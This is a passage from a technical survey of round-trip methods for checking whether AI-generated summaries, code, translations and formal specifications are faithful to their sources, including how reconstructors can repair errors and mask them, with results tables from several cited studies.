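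These scores combine all kinds of error, so differences between kinds mostly have to be inferred. Questions built from names and noun phrases are suited to catching wrong people, prices and dates, but they are weaker on verbs. If a summary wrongly said that the county refused to pay half of the cost, QAGS might generate the question "Who refused to pay half of the cost?" A model that matched the remaining words could still find "the county" in the article, and the false claim would pass. An entailment model or a judge is given the whole claim, so it can at least check the verb.

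A judge can still miss a small error in a long summary. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) found that judging each point of a summary separately agreed with human judgments much better than judging all the points together. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) likewise gives the judge one sentence at a time and tells it to answer "not faithful" when in doubt. With that instruction, a judge should reject the Hartwell sentence because of the date, though it will probably also reject more faithful sentences.

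Question-based methods are still used where a verdict alone isn't enough. *QFS-Composer* (2026) uses QAGS and QuestEval for summaries in low-resource languages. *LongSumEval* (2026) has language models write and answer the questions, and it scores coverage and consistency separately. It uses the results as feedback for revising the summary, where a failed question about the opening date is more useful than a low score.

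## Code checked by running what comes back

Two programs can be run on the same inputs, so they can be compared more reliably than two summaries or two pictures. But a language model that rebuilds a program from a description can still guess what the description left out.

### One function, described and rebuilt

This short Python function averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
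    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The second and third lines handle an empty list, which has no average. Without them, the function would divide by zero and crash.

In round-trip correctness, a method from Allamanis and colleagues, a model describes the body of the function, and the same model then writes a new body from the description. Suppose the description is "Add up the numbers and divide by how many there are." The new body will probably contain only the last line of the original. The function would then pass a test that `average([2, 4])` returns 3 but crash on a test that `average([])` returns 0, so the check would reject the description.

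A similar case involved real code that skipped items that had appeared recently in a list. The code discarded an old item from its record of recent items only when the record was full. Gemini Pro's first description left out that condition, its second included it, and its third was wrong. Only the second led to code that passed the tests, so the score was 1/3. Allamanis and colleagues often saw descriptions miss an important part of the logic.

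The score is an average over all the attempts:

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f · N_b)) Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

N_f is the number of descriptions y, N_b is the number of programs x̂ written from each description, and sim is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

### What the description adds

The second model can also restore an edge case that the description left out. Given the name `average`, it may add a line for empty lists because a lot of published code has one. This repair lets the tests pass even though the description never mentioned empty lists.

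To measure how much the reconstructor can do unaided, Allamanis and colleagues replace the description with the comment "TODO: Implement." and run the tests again. They call the difference the *lift*:

L(x) = RTC(x) − E[sim(x̂₀, x)]

where x̂₀ is a program written from the bare comment. If two of three descriptions of `average` lead to passing code, the score is 0.67. If the bare comment leads to passing code half the time, the lift is only 0.17.

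The table shows the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The first column gives the usual benchmark score, how often a model writes correct code from a human-written description. The third column is the round-trip score minus the lift.

| | Human description | Round trip | No description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
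| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same round-trip score, but Nano 2 would have reached four-fifths of its score without any description. The score alone would make the two models' descriptions look equally good.

A high lift doesn't rule out repair either, because a description may explain the main calculation well but omit an edge case that the reconstructor fills in from patterns learned in training.

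In a second experiment, Gemini Pro described a change to a piece of code, then applied the change to the old version using only its description. It reproduced the new version exactly in 12.9% of cases, with a lift of 12.4 points. The lift accounts for nearly the whole score because a change can rarely be guessed from the old code alone.

### Benchmarks and real projects

Across seven models, the round-trip score had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the usual score on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-analysis problems. The Spearman correlations were 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.81 on ARCADE. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that round-trip correctness is a valid measure of how well models perform.

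The usual score measures only how well a model writes code from a description, which is the reconstructor's task. The correlation therefore supports using round trips to rank models by coding ability, but it is weak evidence that a passing description is faithful. Nobody rated the descriptions on a large scale.

The method works on any code with tests, so Allamanis and colleagues could apply it to 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects. Scores varied widely between projects. They were very high for a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest for jedi, a tool that analyses Python code. Models have probably seen many copies of the textbook algorithms, so some of that high score may come from recall.

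The tests were weak even in these projects. When Allamanis and colleagues deleted randomly chosen pieces of code that the tests ran, about 40% of the deletions changed no test result. They left those pieces out, because any description of them would have passed. The tests for the remaining pieces could detect a complete deletion, but they may not have detected a missing edge case.

### Repeating the loop

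In *Beyond Accuracy*, Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model stays consistent with itself over repeated round trips. In their method, IdentityChain, a model writes a program from an English task, describes its own program, writes a new program from that description, and so on for five rounds. The comparator checks whether each program gives the same outputs as the one before, including the same wrong answers and error messages. After the first program, every function is named "func", so the model can't guess its purpose from the name.

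GPT-4's first program was correct on 122 of 163 problems and wrong on the other 41. Its programs kept the same behaviour through all five rounds on 124 problems. The first program was correct on 104 of these and wrong on 20.

The descriptions in those 20 cases may well have been faithful, since an accurate description of a faulty program should reproduce the same fault. But the loop can't reveal that the first program failed to do what the English task asked. Allamanis and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from code that already passes its tests.

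Min and colleagues argue that self-consistency is a different quality from accuracy. GPT-3.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 on these problems (71.8% compared with 74.8%), but it stayed consistent for five rounds on only 50.3% of them, compared with 76.1% for GPT-4. The distinction matters when comparing two models of similar accuracy. Across all the models they tested, though, the more accurate ones were generally also more consistent, and their figures for the two measures have a correlation of about 0.92.

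### Generating the inputs automatically

Many pieces of code have no tests. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) instead uses *differential fuzzing*, in which a program generates many inputs and runs the original and the rebuilt code on each. The score is the share of inputs for which the two outputs are identical.

Generated inputs can include cases that no programmer thought of, but a score based on the share of matching outputs can hide a rare failure. If one generated input in a hundred is an empty list, the version of `average` that doesn't handle empty lists scores 0.99. Testing more inputs of the same kind makes that score more precise but doesn't lower it, so a faithfulness check should look at any disagreement as well as the score. Clover and similar systems go further by checking code against a formal contract that covers every permitted input.

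SONAR gives the rebuilding model the function's name and input types. A name like `average` can therefore lead the model to make a repair, which Min and colleagues had tried to prevent. Dristi and Dwyer report 90% agreement with annotated summaries, but this figure combines correctness with three other qualities, including fluency.

One of those qualities, abstraction, helps detect literal copying. A summary that describes the code line by line is easy to turn back into the same code, even if it explains nothing. To score abstraction, several models each write several programs from the summary, and a comparator measures how much the programs differ. If the summary specifies the variable names and data structures, the programs will be nearly identical and the score will be low. Allamanis and colleagues' limit of 128 characters also makes copying harder, though a short function could still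 fit.

### Between programming languages

When a model translates a program into another programming language, the translation can be checked by running it, so translating it back is often unnecessary. Skipping that step also means that no second model can fix errors in the translation while reconstructing the original. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a system that translates C into Rust and runs both versions on random inputs. The paper calls this a weak check of equivalence because it covers only the inputs tried.

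Such a comparison must still give both programs the same data. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026) describes a system for translating Go into Rust in which a language model writes the code that converts values between the two languages. The system tests this code with two round trips, first from Go to an intermediate format and back, then from Go through that format to Rust and back. If only the second trip fails, the system rewrites just the Rust side of the conversion code.

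This test can miss an error that both conversions make. If the conversion into Rust swaps a rectangle's width and height and the conversion back swaps them again, every rectangle returns intact. Comparing a Go function with its Rust translation might expose the swap, but not if the function calculates area, because width times height is the same in either order.

Automatic comparison also causes false alarms unrelated to the translation. Models often surround their code with explanations, and a program has to extract the code before running it. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), a test of eight open models on twelve language pairs, a better extraction method changed the measured accuracy by about 53% in relative terms.

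Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, tested models more strictly by having them work through compression algorithms without running them, counting a single wrong character as a failure. The simplest algorithm turns "aaab" into "three a's, one b". The best of 15 open models, QwQ-32B, compressed 57.6% of the texts correctly with this algorithm when given five attempts at each, and decompressed 53.2%. No model correctly compressed any text with Huffman coding, a more complicated method. Maveli and colleagues also report that models often succeeded in each direction separately but failed the round trip. The largest model had 33 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

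### Edits that should cancel out

The same idea works for documents when an edit can be exactly reversed. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, a model splits an organisation's ledger into a file for each category of expense. In a separate session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order, which should match the original.

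The documents went through ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The table shows how much of the content survived, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

About 80% of the total loss came from individual round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it essentially undamaged. The tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months apart, so newer models probably do even better.

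Each field had its own program for comparing documents. The recipe program read the ingredients, steps and tips into a structured list, so that 0.2 kg of butter matched 200 g but not 800 g. Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with the programs' results, and only 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. But they treated the programs' results as correct, so any mistake in a program counted against the judge.

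A document can return intact even though the first edit was wrong. If a model splits a ledger into files by category and puts a hotel bill in the food file, merging the files in date order still returns the bill to its proper place. The final comparison then shows no difference, even though the food file had the wrong total.

Laban and colleagues assume that errors in the two steps rarely cancel, and note that low scores matched real damage when they inspected the documents. This is good evidence against false alarms, but it doesn't rule out false passes, which would have high scores. They also had GPT 5.4 judge whether the model had attempted the whole task in 12,409 individual edits. Even in round trips that scored 98 or more, it classed 9.5% of the edits as only partly carried out. An edit that changes less is easier to undo, so Laban and colleagues recommend reading the score as a measure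 of how well content survives, not of how well a model performed any one edit.

### When an ordinary program draws the picture

Most of these checks use a language model for the reconstruction, which may fill in likely content instead of following the output. For some tasks, an ordinary program can do the reconstruction instead. A model can turn a picture of a chart into plotting code, a screenshot into a web page, a drawing into a list of shapes, or a printed formula into LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. A *renderer*, such as a web browser or a plotting library, then runs the code and draws an image to compare with the original.

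In the earlier example of repair, a caption called a red stop sign blue, and the text-to-image model painted it red anyway. If a model instead writes drawing code with a blue stop sign, the browser draws it blue. The browser has no information about what stop signs usually look like, so it can't correct the mistake, and the comparator can detect the wrong colour.

The same is true of numbers. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 12, 15 and 9, and the model writes 12, 15 and 19. The renderer will draw the third bar at more than twice its original height, however unlikely the new figure is. The renderer is also much less likely to share the model's errors, because it follows fixed rules and was not trained on the same examples. The same version of a renderer with the same fonts will normally draw the same picture every time, so the result varies little by chance.

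Renderers fill in some missing details. A plotting library chooses a colour if the code doesn't give one, and a browser usually displays a page even if a closing tag is missing. If the original chart used the library's standard blue, code that never mentions colour still matches it. These defaults can hide an omission, but they don't replace a wrong value in the code.

A model could still copy the original literally, for example by "rebuilding" a web page as one large image of the screenshot. Every pixel would match, but the page would have no selectable text or working buttons. Similarly, chart code could draw rectangles at fixed positions without containing any of the data. Changing one number and redrawing the chart would expose this, because the bars wouldn't move.

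A description of code can also pass the check by listing the test answers without explaining how to compute them. If a description of `average` contains only "return 3 for [2, 4] and 0 for an empty list", the rebuilt function may store those two answers and pass both tests. Running it on a new list, such as [1, 7], would reveal the problem.

Two pictures can also match when the information behind them differs. On a chart 300 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 1,200, each pixel represents four units, so bars for 1,001 and 1,002 look the same. Two data points in the same place look like one, and a link to the wrong address doesn't change a screenshot. If the original data are available, comparing them with the numbers in the code is a better test than comparing pictures. If the picture is the only source, code that gives either 1,001 or 1,002 is more precise than the picture supports.

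The comparator can also err in both directions. A slightly different font may move everything below the title by a few pixels and produce a large difference between two equally correct charts. Replacing "million" with "billion" on an axis changes one letter and very few pixels but makes every value on the chart a thousand times too large.

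## Formal specifications translated back into plain language

Testing a program reveals an error only if one of the test inputs triggers it. In formal verification, a developer writes a formal specification, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input. But the verifier doesn't check whether the specification matches what the developer wanted, so a proof can be valid even if the specification is wrong.

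In an example from Amster and colleagues, a program should sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Formal mathematics has the same problem. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) present a model's translation of an exam question into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The question asked for a proof that a certain sequence is arithmetic, but the Lean version assumed this conclusion, which made the proof trivial.

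Such errors are common. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark of verified programs whose creators read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the task.

In a round-trip check for these errors, the source is the English requirement, the output is the formal specification, and the reconstruction is an English description of that specification. Describing a specification seems easier than writing one. Amster and colleagues mention a 2022 observation that Codex, an OpenAI model, translated formal statements into English far more reliably than English into formal statements.

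### Early uses

In *Lean Workbook*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the round trip to filter training data. They had a model translate mathematics problems into Lean and back into English, then used a separate request to check whether the two English versions posed the same problem. They ended up with about 57,000 pairs of English and Lean problems.

*FMC* (2025) adds retries to a similar system. If a statement fails Lean's syntax check or the comparison of English texts, the system adds the error to the prompt and tries again. Retrying can recover a problem whose translation was wrongly rejected, but it also creates more chances for an incorrect translation to pass.

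In *Clover* (2023), Sun, Sheng and colleagues checked programs in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. Each program came with a short English description and formal annotations stating what the program guarantees. In one check, a model wrote a new description from the annotations alone, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the original.

The full set of checks accepted up to 87% of the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones. Amster and colleagues report that a single attempt at the round trip from annotations to English, used alone, accepted all 60 correct programs but rejected only 40% to 70% of each class of incorrect ones. The other checks, which include Dafny's verifier, must have caught the remaining incorrect programs.

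### Both checks on the same labelled pairs

Amster and colleagues compared the round trip with a direct check, which none of these projects did. They used 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal specifications. The specifications are in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs: Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

The 1,380 unfaithful pairs are correct pairs that were edited to change their meaning, for example by negating a theorem, changing a number or replacing "less than" with "at most". Another 1,029 pairs were edited without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation or merging two clauses, and are labelled faithful. Without them, a judge could score well just by spotting signs of editing. For Dafny and Lean, a computer proved each of these rewrites equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the rewrites follow rules of logic that hold for any statement.

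One Dafny requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the edited specification described removing the last element. Claude Haiku 4.5 read only the specification and wrote that the result contained "all elements except the last one". Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared this with the requirement and reported the mismatch.

For the direct check, Sonnet received the requirement and the specification in one request and answered yes or no. A second version added the round-trip judge's guidance, which listed harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The table gives each method's macro recall, the average of the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs it rejects.

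| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct check with guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Round trip, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Round trip, judge sees only English | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The round trip scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain direct check and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the better-informed one. Leaving some of the harmless rewrites out of the guidance changed its score by at most 0.8 points, so the guidance did not merely supply the answers.

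Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on both the original and rewritten specifications. On Lean, false passes became more common. The table shows the two parts of the macro recall for Lean, with the first column calculated from the other two.

| | Faithful pairs accepted | Unfaithful pairs rejected | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check with guidance | 70.5% | 95.9% | 83.2 |
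| Round trip, judge sees only English | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.9 |

The direct check passed 4.1% of unfaithful Lean statements, and the round trip passed 11.6%. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are unfaithful, as in the earlier worked example, 0.6% of the outputs that pass the direct check would be unfaithful, compared with 1.5% for the round trip. However, the direct check would reject about 266 faithful outputs, and the round trip about 113. Someone who can easily generate another specification might therefore prefer the direct check, despite its lower macro recall.

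The Lean pairs include 343 small changes to numbers and inequalities, and an English description can blur such details, which may explain the missed errors. On Dafny, the round trip reduced both kinds of mistake, lowering false passes from 7.7% to 5.5%. The Isabelle and Rocq results are less informative about false passes because simple negations, the easiest errors to notice, make up 92% and 83% of the unfaithful pairs.

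### Keeping the reconstructor blind

Amster and colleagues also tested showing the requirement to the model that describes the specification. Macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the share of unfaithful pairs that the check caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. On Dafny, false passes rose from 5.5% to at least 11.5%. A model that can see the requirement can repair a faulty specification in its description, by describing the required behavior instead of what the specification actually states.

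Keeping the reconstructor blind does not explain the whole gain. On Isabelle, the version that saw the requirement still scored 89.9, 4.6 points above the better-informed direct check. It probably also helps to interpret the specification before comparing it with the requirement. The direct check had to answer yes or no without first writing out what the specification meant, so part of the round trip's advantage may come from the extra writing.

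The reconstructor wasn't completely blind to the intention in the main test either, because the Dafny specification for removing the front element declares a method called `remove_front`. Haiku reported the error anyway, but names like `remove_front` or `average` can prompt a reconstructor to repair an error instead of reporting it.

An earlier version of the experiment had a more serious leak. The round-trip prompts, but not the direct-check prompts, included each item's identifier, which recorded how the researchers had edited the item. Amster and colleagues removed this information and ran the tests again.

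Withholding the specification from the judge mainly helps to prevent false alarms, whereas the blind reconstructor helps to prevent false passes. When the judge could see the specification, macro recall fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points because the judge rejected more faithful pairs. On Lean, however, the reported figures imply that this version caught 92% to 94% of the unfaithful pairs, compared with 88% when the judge saw only English.

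### The effect of a stronger judge

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges, keeping Haiku as the reconstructor. They used the version in which the judge also sees the specification. The table gives macro recall on Lean.

| Judge | Direct check | Direct check with guidance | Round trip, judge also sees the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
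| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

The weakest judge gained 27.5 points from the round trip, presumably because Haiku had already done the difficult part, translating the Lean statement into English. With Gemini, the strongest judge, the round trip scored within one point of the better-informed direct check in all four languages. When Gemini also wrote the descriptions, its scores changed by at most 1.1 points.

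These results don't show how Gemini would perform if it saw only the two English texts, the version that worked better for Sonnet. But Gemini's direct check was already so accurate that it had little room to improve. On Lean, that check scored 6.7 points higher than the best round trip with Sonnet, so switching judges helped more than adding a reconstruction.

### Why *Mathesis* favoured the direct check

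Yu and colleagues had compared the two methods a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They used DeepSeek-V3 in every role, tested the methods on Lean translations of problems from China's university entrance exam, and had people label which translations were faithful.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
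| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision here appears to mean the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall the share of faithful statements that the check accepts. *F1* is their harmonic mean. One sentence in the paper fits the reverse reading, in which unfaithful statements count as positives, but elsewhere Yu and colleagues use "false positives" for unfaithful statements that pass the check.

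On this reading, the direct check accepted every faithful statement, along with about 37 unfaithful ones for every 100 faithful statements in the test. The round trip accepted only about 4 unfaithful ones, but it also rejected half of the faithful statements and had a lower F1. The odds that an accepted statement was faithful were therefore about 13 to 1 for the round trip and less than 3 to 1 for the direct check.

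Part of the clash therefore comes from the choice of measure. Yu and colleagues don't report how many statements were unfaithful, so readers can't calculate macro recall from their figures. The round trip would have scored higher on macro recall if less than about 40% of the statements were unfaithful, and the direct check would have scored higher above that share.

The measure can't explain everything, because the round trip was the stricter method in *Mathesis* but the more lenient one in Amster and colleagues' test. Several differences in design could account for this:

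- Yu and colleagues told their direct judge to break each problem into parts and reason step by step. Amster and colleagues' direct judge gave only a yes or no. The extra reasoning may have helped the direct judge in *Mathesis* to recognise that a differently worded formal statement was faithful.
- Amster and colleagues told their reconstructor to ignore structure that carries no meaning, and gave the judge a list of harmless differences. They also dropped an earlier instruction to be strict. Without such guidance, a judge can treat a change of wording as an error.
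- The exam problems often have several conditions, and the round trip can raise a false alarm if the reconstructor describes any one of them badly. Most of Amster and colleagues' harmless rewrites were simple logical additions that their reconstructor had instructions to ignore.
- DeepSeek-V3 was also an older model and may have written poorer descriptions. A weak judge alone would not explain the result, since weaker judges gained most from the round trip in the later test.

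Neither study changed these factors one at a time across both sets of problems, so their relative importance is unknown.

The best method in *Mathesis* was LeanScorer, a more detailed direct check. It uses one request to list a problem's conditions and conclusions, and another to compare each item with the Lean statement. Any major mismatch makes the score zero, and minor mismatches reduce it. Its precision was slightly higher than the round trip's, and it rejected only 11% of the faithful statements. But LeanScorer sometimes accepted statements whose conclusion was "True", which any prover can prove without solving the problem.

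### Comparing one clause at a time

Liu and colleagues also compare texts part by part, but they do so after a round trip. Their system, Monty, generates five formal versions of an English statement about Java code and describes each in English. A judge then checks whether every clause in the original appears in the description and vice versa. Monty repeats this judgement eight times and averages the scores.

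They tested several checks on the formal versions that OpenAI's open model GPT-oss had generated. The table gives each check's AUROC, the chance that it scores a correct version higher than an incorrect one.

| | Judge sees code context | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct check | yes | 0.622 |
| Simple round trip | no | 0.610 |
| Clause-by-clause round trip | no | 0.618 |
| Clause-by-clause round trip | yes | 0.659 |

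The simple round trip did slightly worse than the direct check, although it had less information. Adding the code's documentation and other context improved the clause-by-clause version more than changing the comparison method did. Even the best score was not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it fell to 0.510 on statements about deliberately faulty code, compared with 0.571 for the direct check.

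Monty's judge also has instructions to ignore fine-grained details and allow reasonable additions, such as explicit limits on a range. This should reduce false alarms caused by wording, but small errors in a specification are often in those details.

The complete system looks more reliable. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model, 75.0% of first attempts on the main set of 416 tasks were correct, compared with 91.6% of the answers Monty returned. But Monty gave no answer on about 72 tasks, and the number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315. Monty also uses compilation and automatically generated tests to choose an answer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the round trip alone.

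### Comparing two formal versions

A judge model can misread English, which is one reason to continue the loop for another step. The system turns the English description back into a formal statement and compares the two formal versions:

x → y → x̂ → ŷ, accept y if y and ŷ are equivalent

Here x is the original English, y is its formal version, x̂ is the English description of y, and ŷ is the formal version of x̂.

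*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) ran this loop on 100 mathematical theorems with five models. It measured only how often the proof system accepted the formal versions as well formed, and did not test equivalence. Rocq accepted about a third of the statements at each step. These counts do not measure faithfulness, because a statement that concludes "True" could pass both times.

In a separate test, the same researchers checked whether translations that Lean accepts are also faithful. They took 322 translations into Lean from other formal languages that Lean had accepted, and tried to prove each equivalent to a reference statement. They succeeded for 54.0%. Some of the others may still be correct, because the automatic proof search can fail on equivalent statements. In 16 cases, however, the search proved the translation from the reference but not the reverse, which suggests that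 the translation was too weak.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a solver, a program that can decide whether two logical formulas are equivalent. If the solver finds a difference, a language model reads all four texts and identifies the step that went wrong. The system then redoes that step, making up to three repair attempts. They tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law.

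The solver compares the two formulas exactly, but it never compares either with the original rule. Suppose a rule bans overtaking near "an intersection or a railroad crossing", and the first formal version omits the crossing. An accurate description of that version will mention only intersections, and so will an accurate formal version of the description. The solver will find the two formulas equivalent, and the check will miss the omission. The repeated code descriptions in IdentityChain had the same weakness and preserved the faults of the first program.

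The loop can still provide evidence if rules that are hard to formalise tend to cause both omissions and inconsistent translations. Amrollahi and colleagues found that failures often involved nested conditions, exceptions or concepts missing from their formal vocabulary. They used an entailment model to compare each original rule with its English description. After repair, the model flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among rules that failed the solver's test as among those that passed. Across all the repair methods, it flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, though legal wording probably caused some false alarms.

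The repair step raised the share of traffic rules that passed from 44.7% to 85.3% when Claude Opus 4.6 performed every step. Its success depends on finding the right error. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first translation in 84% of the traffic rules that failed when it was instructed to examine the steps in order, and in 9% of the same cases without that instruction.

One of the researchers also judged 25 formal versions from the Claude system without seeing the solver's verdicts. One of the 14 that had passed contained a minor error, as did three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight that failed were faithful, so most of the rejections in this small sample were false alarms. A difference in error rates between the two groups at least this large, in the expected direction, would occur by chance about one time in five.

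## When the reconstructor shares the generator's knowledge or errors

Hiding the source from the reconstructor doesn't remove what it learned in training. That learning can lead it to make repairs or to share an error with the generator, and people often call both shared bias.

Suppose an English source puts the cost of a dam at "$2 billion", and the generator translates the figure into Spanish as "2 millones", which means 2 million. A reconstructor that has learned roughly what dams cost may repair the error by returning "$2 billion". If the generator instead writes "2 billones", a Spanish reader would think the dam costs $2 trillion, because a Spanish *billón* is a million million. A reconstructor that shares the generator's error and treats "billón" as "billion" returns the original figure.

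Switching to another capable reconstructor may change little in cases of repair, because repair relies on correct knowledge that most capable models have. A shared error depends on the reconstructor's knowledge being wrong, so a model that had learned the Spanish word correctly would return "$2 trillion" and expose the mistake.

When researchers plant errors in good translations, they can test whether the reconstructor repairs them, but not whether it shares the generator's mistakes, because the generator didn't make the planted errors. Measuring shared errors requires real mistakes that people have found in a generator's outputs.

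### Planted errors in farm machinery manuals

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured repair in operator manuals for farm machinery. A manufacturer may publish a manual in more than 20 languages and rarely has a reviewer for each. One engineer who reads only English could instead compare the original with a back-translation of each version. New manuals reuse much of the text of older ones, so training the back-translator on the company's past manuals looks like an improvement.

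Oksanen used EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model for European languages. The data came from 12 manuals from one manufacturer, ten for training and two for testing. The test set contains 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, one per passage. A program made some of these errors by changing numbers and units. A language model made the others by replacing words with their opposites, weakening "must" to "should" or "may", and removing negations and conditions.

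EuroLLM then translated each altered passage back into English, both before and after training. Simple rules counted an error as detected if the English showed the altered content, such as 300 hours instead of 30. Oksanen also trained a separate copy of the model as a direct checker. The table gives the percentage of errors each method detected and how often each flagged unaltered translations.

| | Back-translation, untrained | Back-translation, trained | Direct checker, untrained | Direct checker, trained |
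|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97 | 93 | 26 | 85 |
| Changed unit | 100 | 88 | 15 | 62 |
| Opposite word | 70 | 60 | 17 | 93 |
| Weakened obligation | 94 | 30 | 20 | 96 |
| Removed negation | 85 | 66 | 28 | 98 |
| All of these | 87 | 67 | 22 | 90 |
| Alerts on unaltered text | 24 | 17 | 19 | 3 |

The table leaves out removed conditions because the rules were often wrong about them. Oksanen manually checked 19 back-translations and could see the removal in all of them, but the rules detected it in only 42%.

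After training, the back-translator hid more errors of every kind in the table, especially weakened obligations. In one test item, the English says that used oil "must be collected and disposed of", but the altered Estonian says only that it should be. The trained back-translator returned "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." It restored the original obligation in 62% of such cases, compared with 3% for the untrained model.

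Meanwhile, the score on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality based on a trained language model, rose from 80.0 to 84.9 on unaltered passages. A score based on correct translations rewards both translating faithfully and restoring the expected English, because the two give the same result when the translation is correct. Most of the gain came from passages close to the training text. On new text, COMET rose only from 76.9 to 77.6, and the share of back-translations that a judge model rated as having the same meaning as the English fell from 80.5% to 67.8%.

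That judge model missed the hidden obligations, however, because it usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent. When it made the comparisons instead of the rules, training seemed to make almost no difference. Oksanen therefore read 117 back-translations without knowing which version of the model had written them. A weakened obligation was visible in all nine examples from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

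Memory explains part of the effect. Before back-translating any test passages, Oksanen predicted that the trained models would hide errors more often in text close to the training manuals than in new text, and they did in all three training runs. For weakened obligations, they hid 71% to 73% of the errors in familiar text and 37% to 49% in new text. But the untrained model had hidden only 3% in new text, so training must also have taught the models a more general tendency to hide these errors.

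That habit may have come from the training data. In 40% of the pairs where the English contained a word such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other-language text had no such word, often because that text used a plain command. A model can correctly learn from these pairs that English manuals use "must", and then write it even where the translation has "should".

A pass from the trained back-translator is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than one from the untrained model. Assuming all the unaltered translations were faithful, about 76% of faithful passages and 13% of altered ones passed before training, a likelihood ratio of 5.8. After training, 83% and 33% passed, a ratio of 2.5. For weakened obligations alone the ratio was about 1.2, so a pass was almost no evidence that the translation had kept the "must". These ratios are rough because any difference counted against an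 unaltered passage, but only the planted change counted against an altered one.

The trained checker's success doesn't show that direct checks are better in general. Without training, the checker did little better than guessing, and back-translation far outperformed it. The training data also differed. The back-translator learned to reproduce the English from about 198,000 translation pairs, while the checker learned to report differences from about 17,000 examples, half of which contained planted errors. Oksanen filtered the checker's data, but not the back-translator's, to remove many pairs with harmless differences in style.

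The checker was also less reliable on real text than the table suggests. Of 20 alerts on unaltered Finnish translations, 19 were false, mostly because of normal Finnish ways of expressing obligation and negation. All the results come from one small model, one manufacturer and artificial errors.

### Repair by general translation systems

General systems seem to repair fewer errors than Oksanen's trained model. *AskQE* (2025), which presents a method based on asking the same questions about a source and its back-translation, includes such a test. GPT-4 could still identify the planted error in the back-translation for 88% of additions, 87% of omissions and 90% of alterations. The remaining 10% to 13% includes any errors that GPT-4 overlooked, so the true repair rate may be lower.

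Telling a model to translate faithfully may help, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Skorobogat and colleagues gave this instruction to the models that preserved awkward wording. Oksanen also told the back-translator not to correct or improve the content, but the trained version did so anyway. The model's size or its training could explain the difference.

*Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that tries to repair faulty code by translating it into English or another programming language and back, then running tests to see whether the bug is gone. In a faithfulness check, a reconstructor that repairs code in this way could hide a bug that the generator introduced.

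### How often models make the same mistakes

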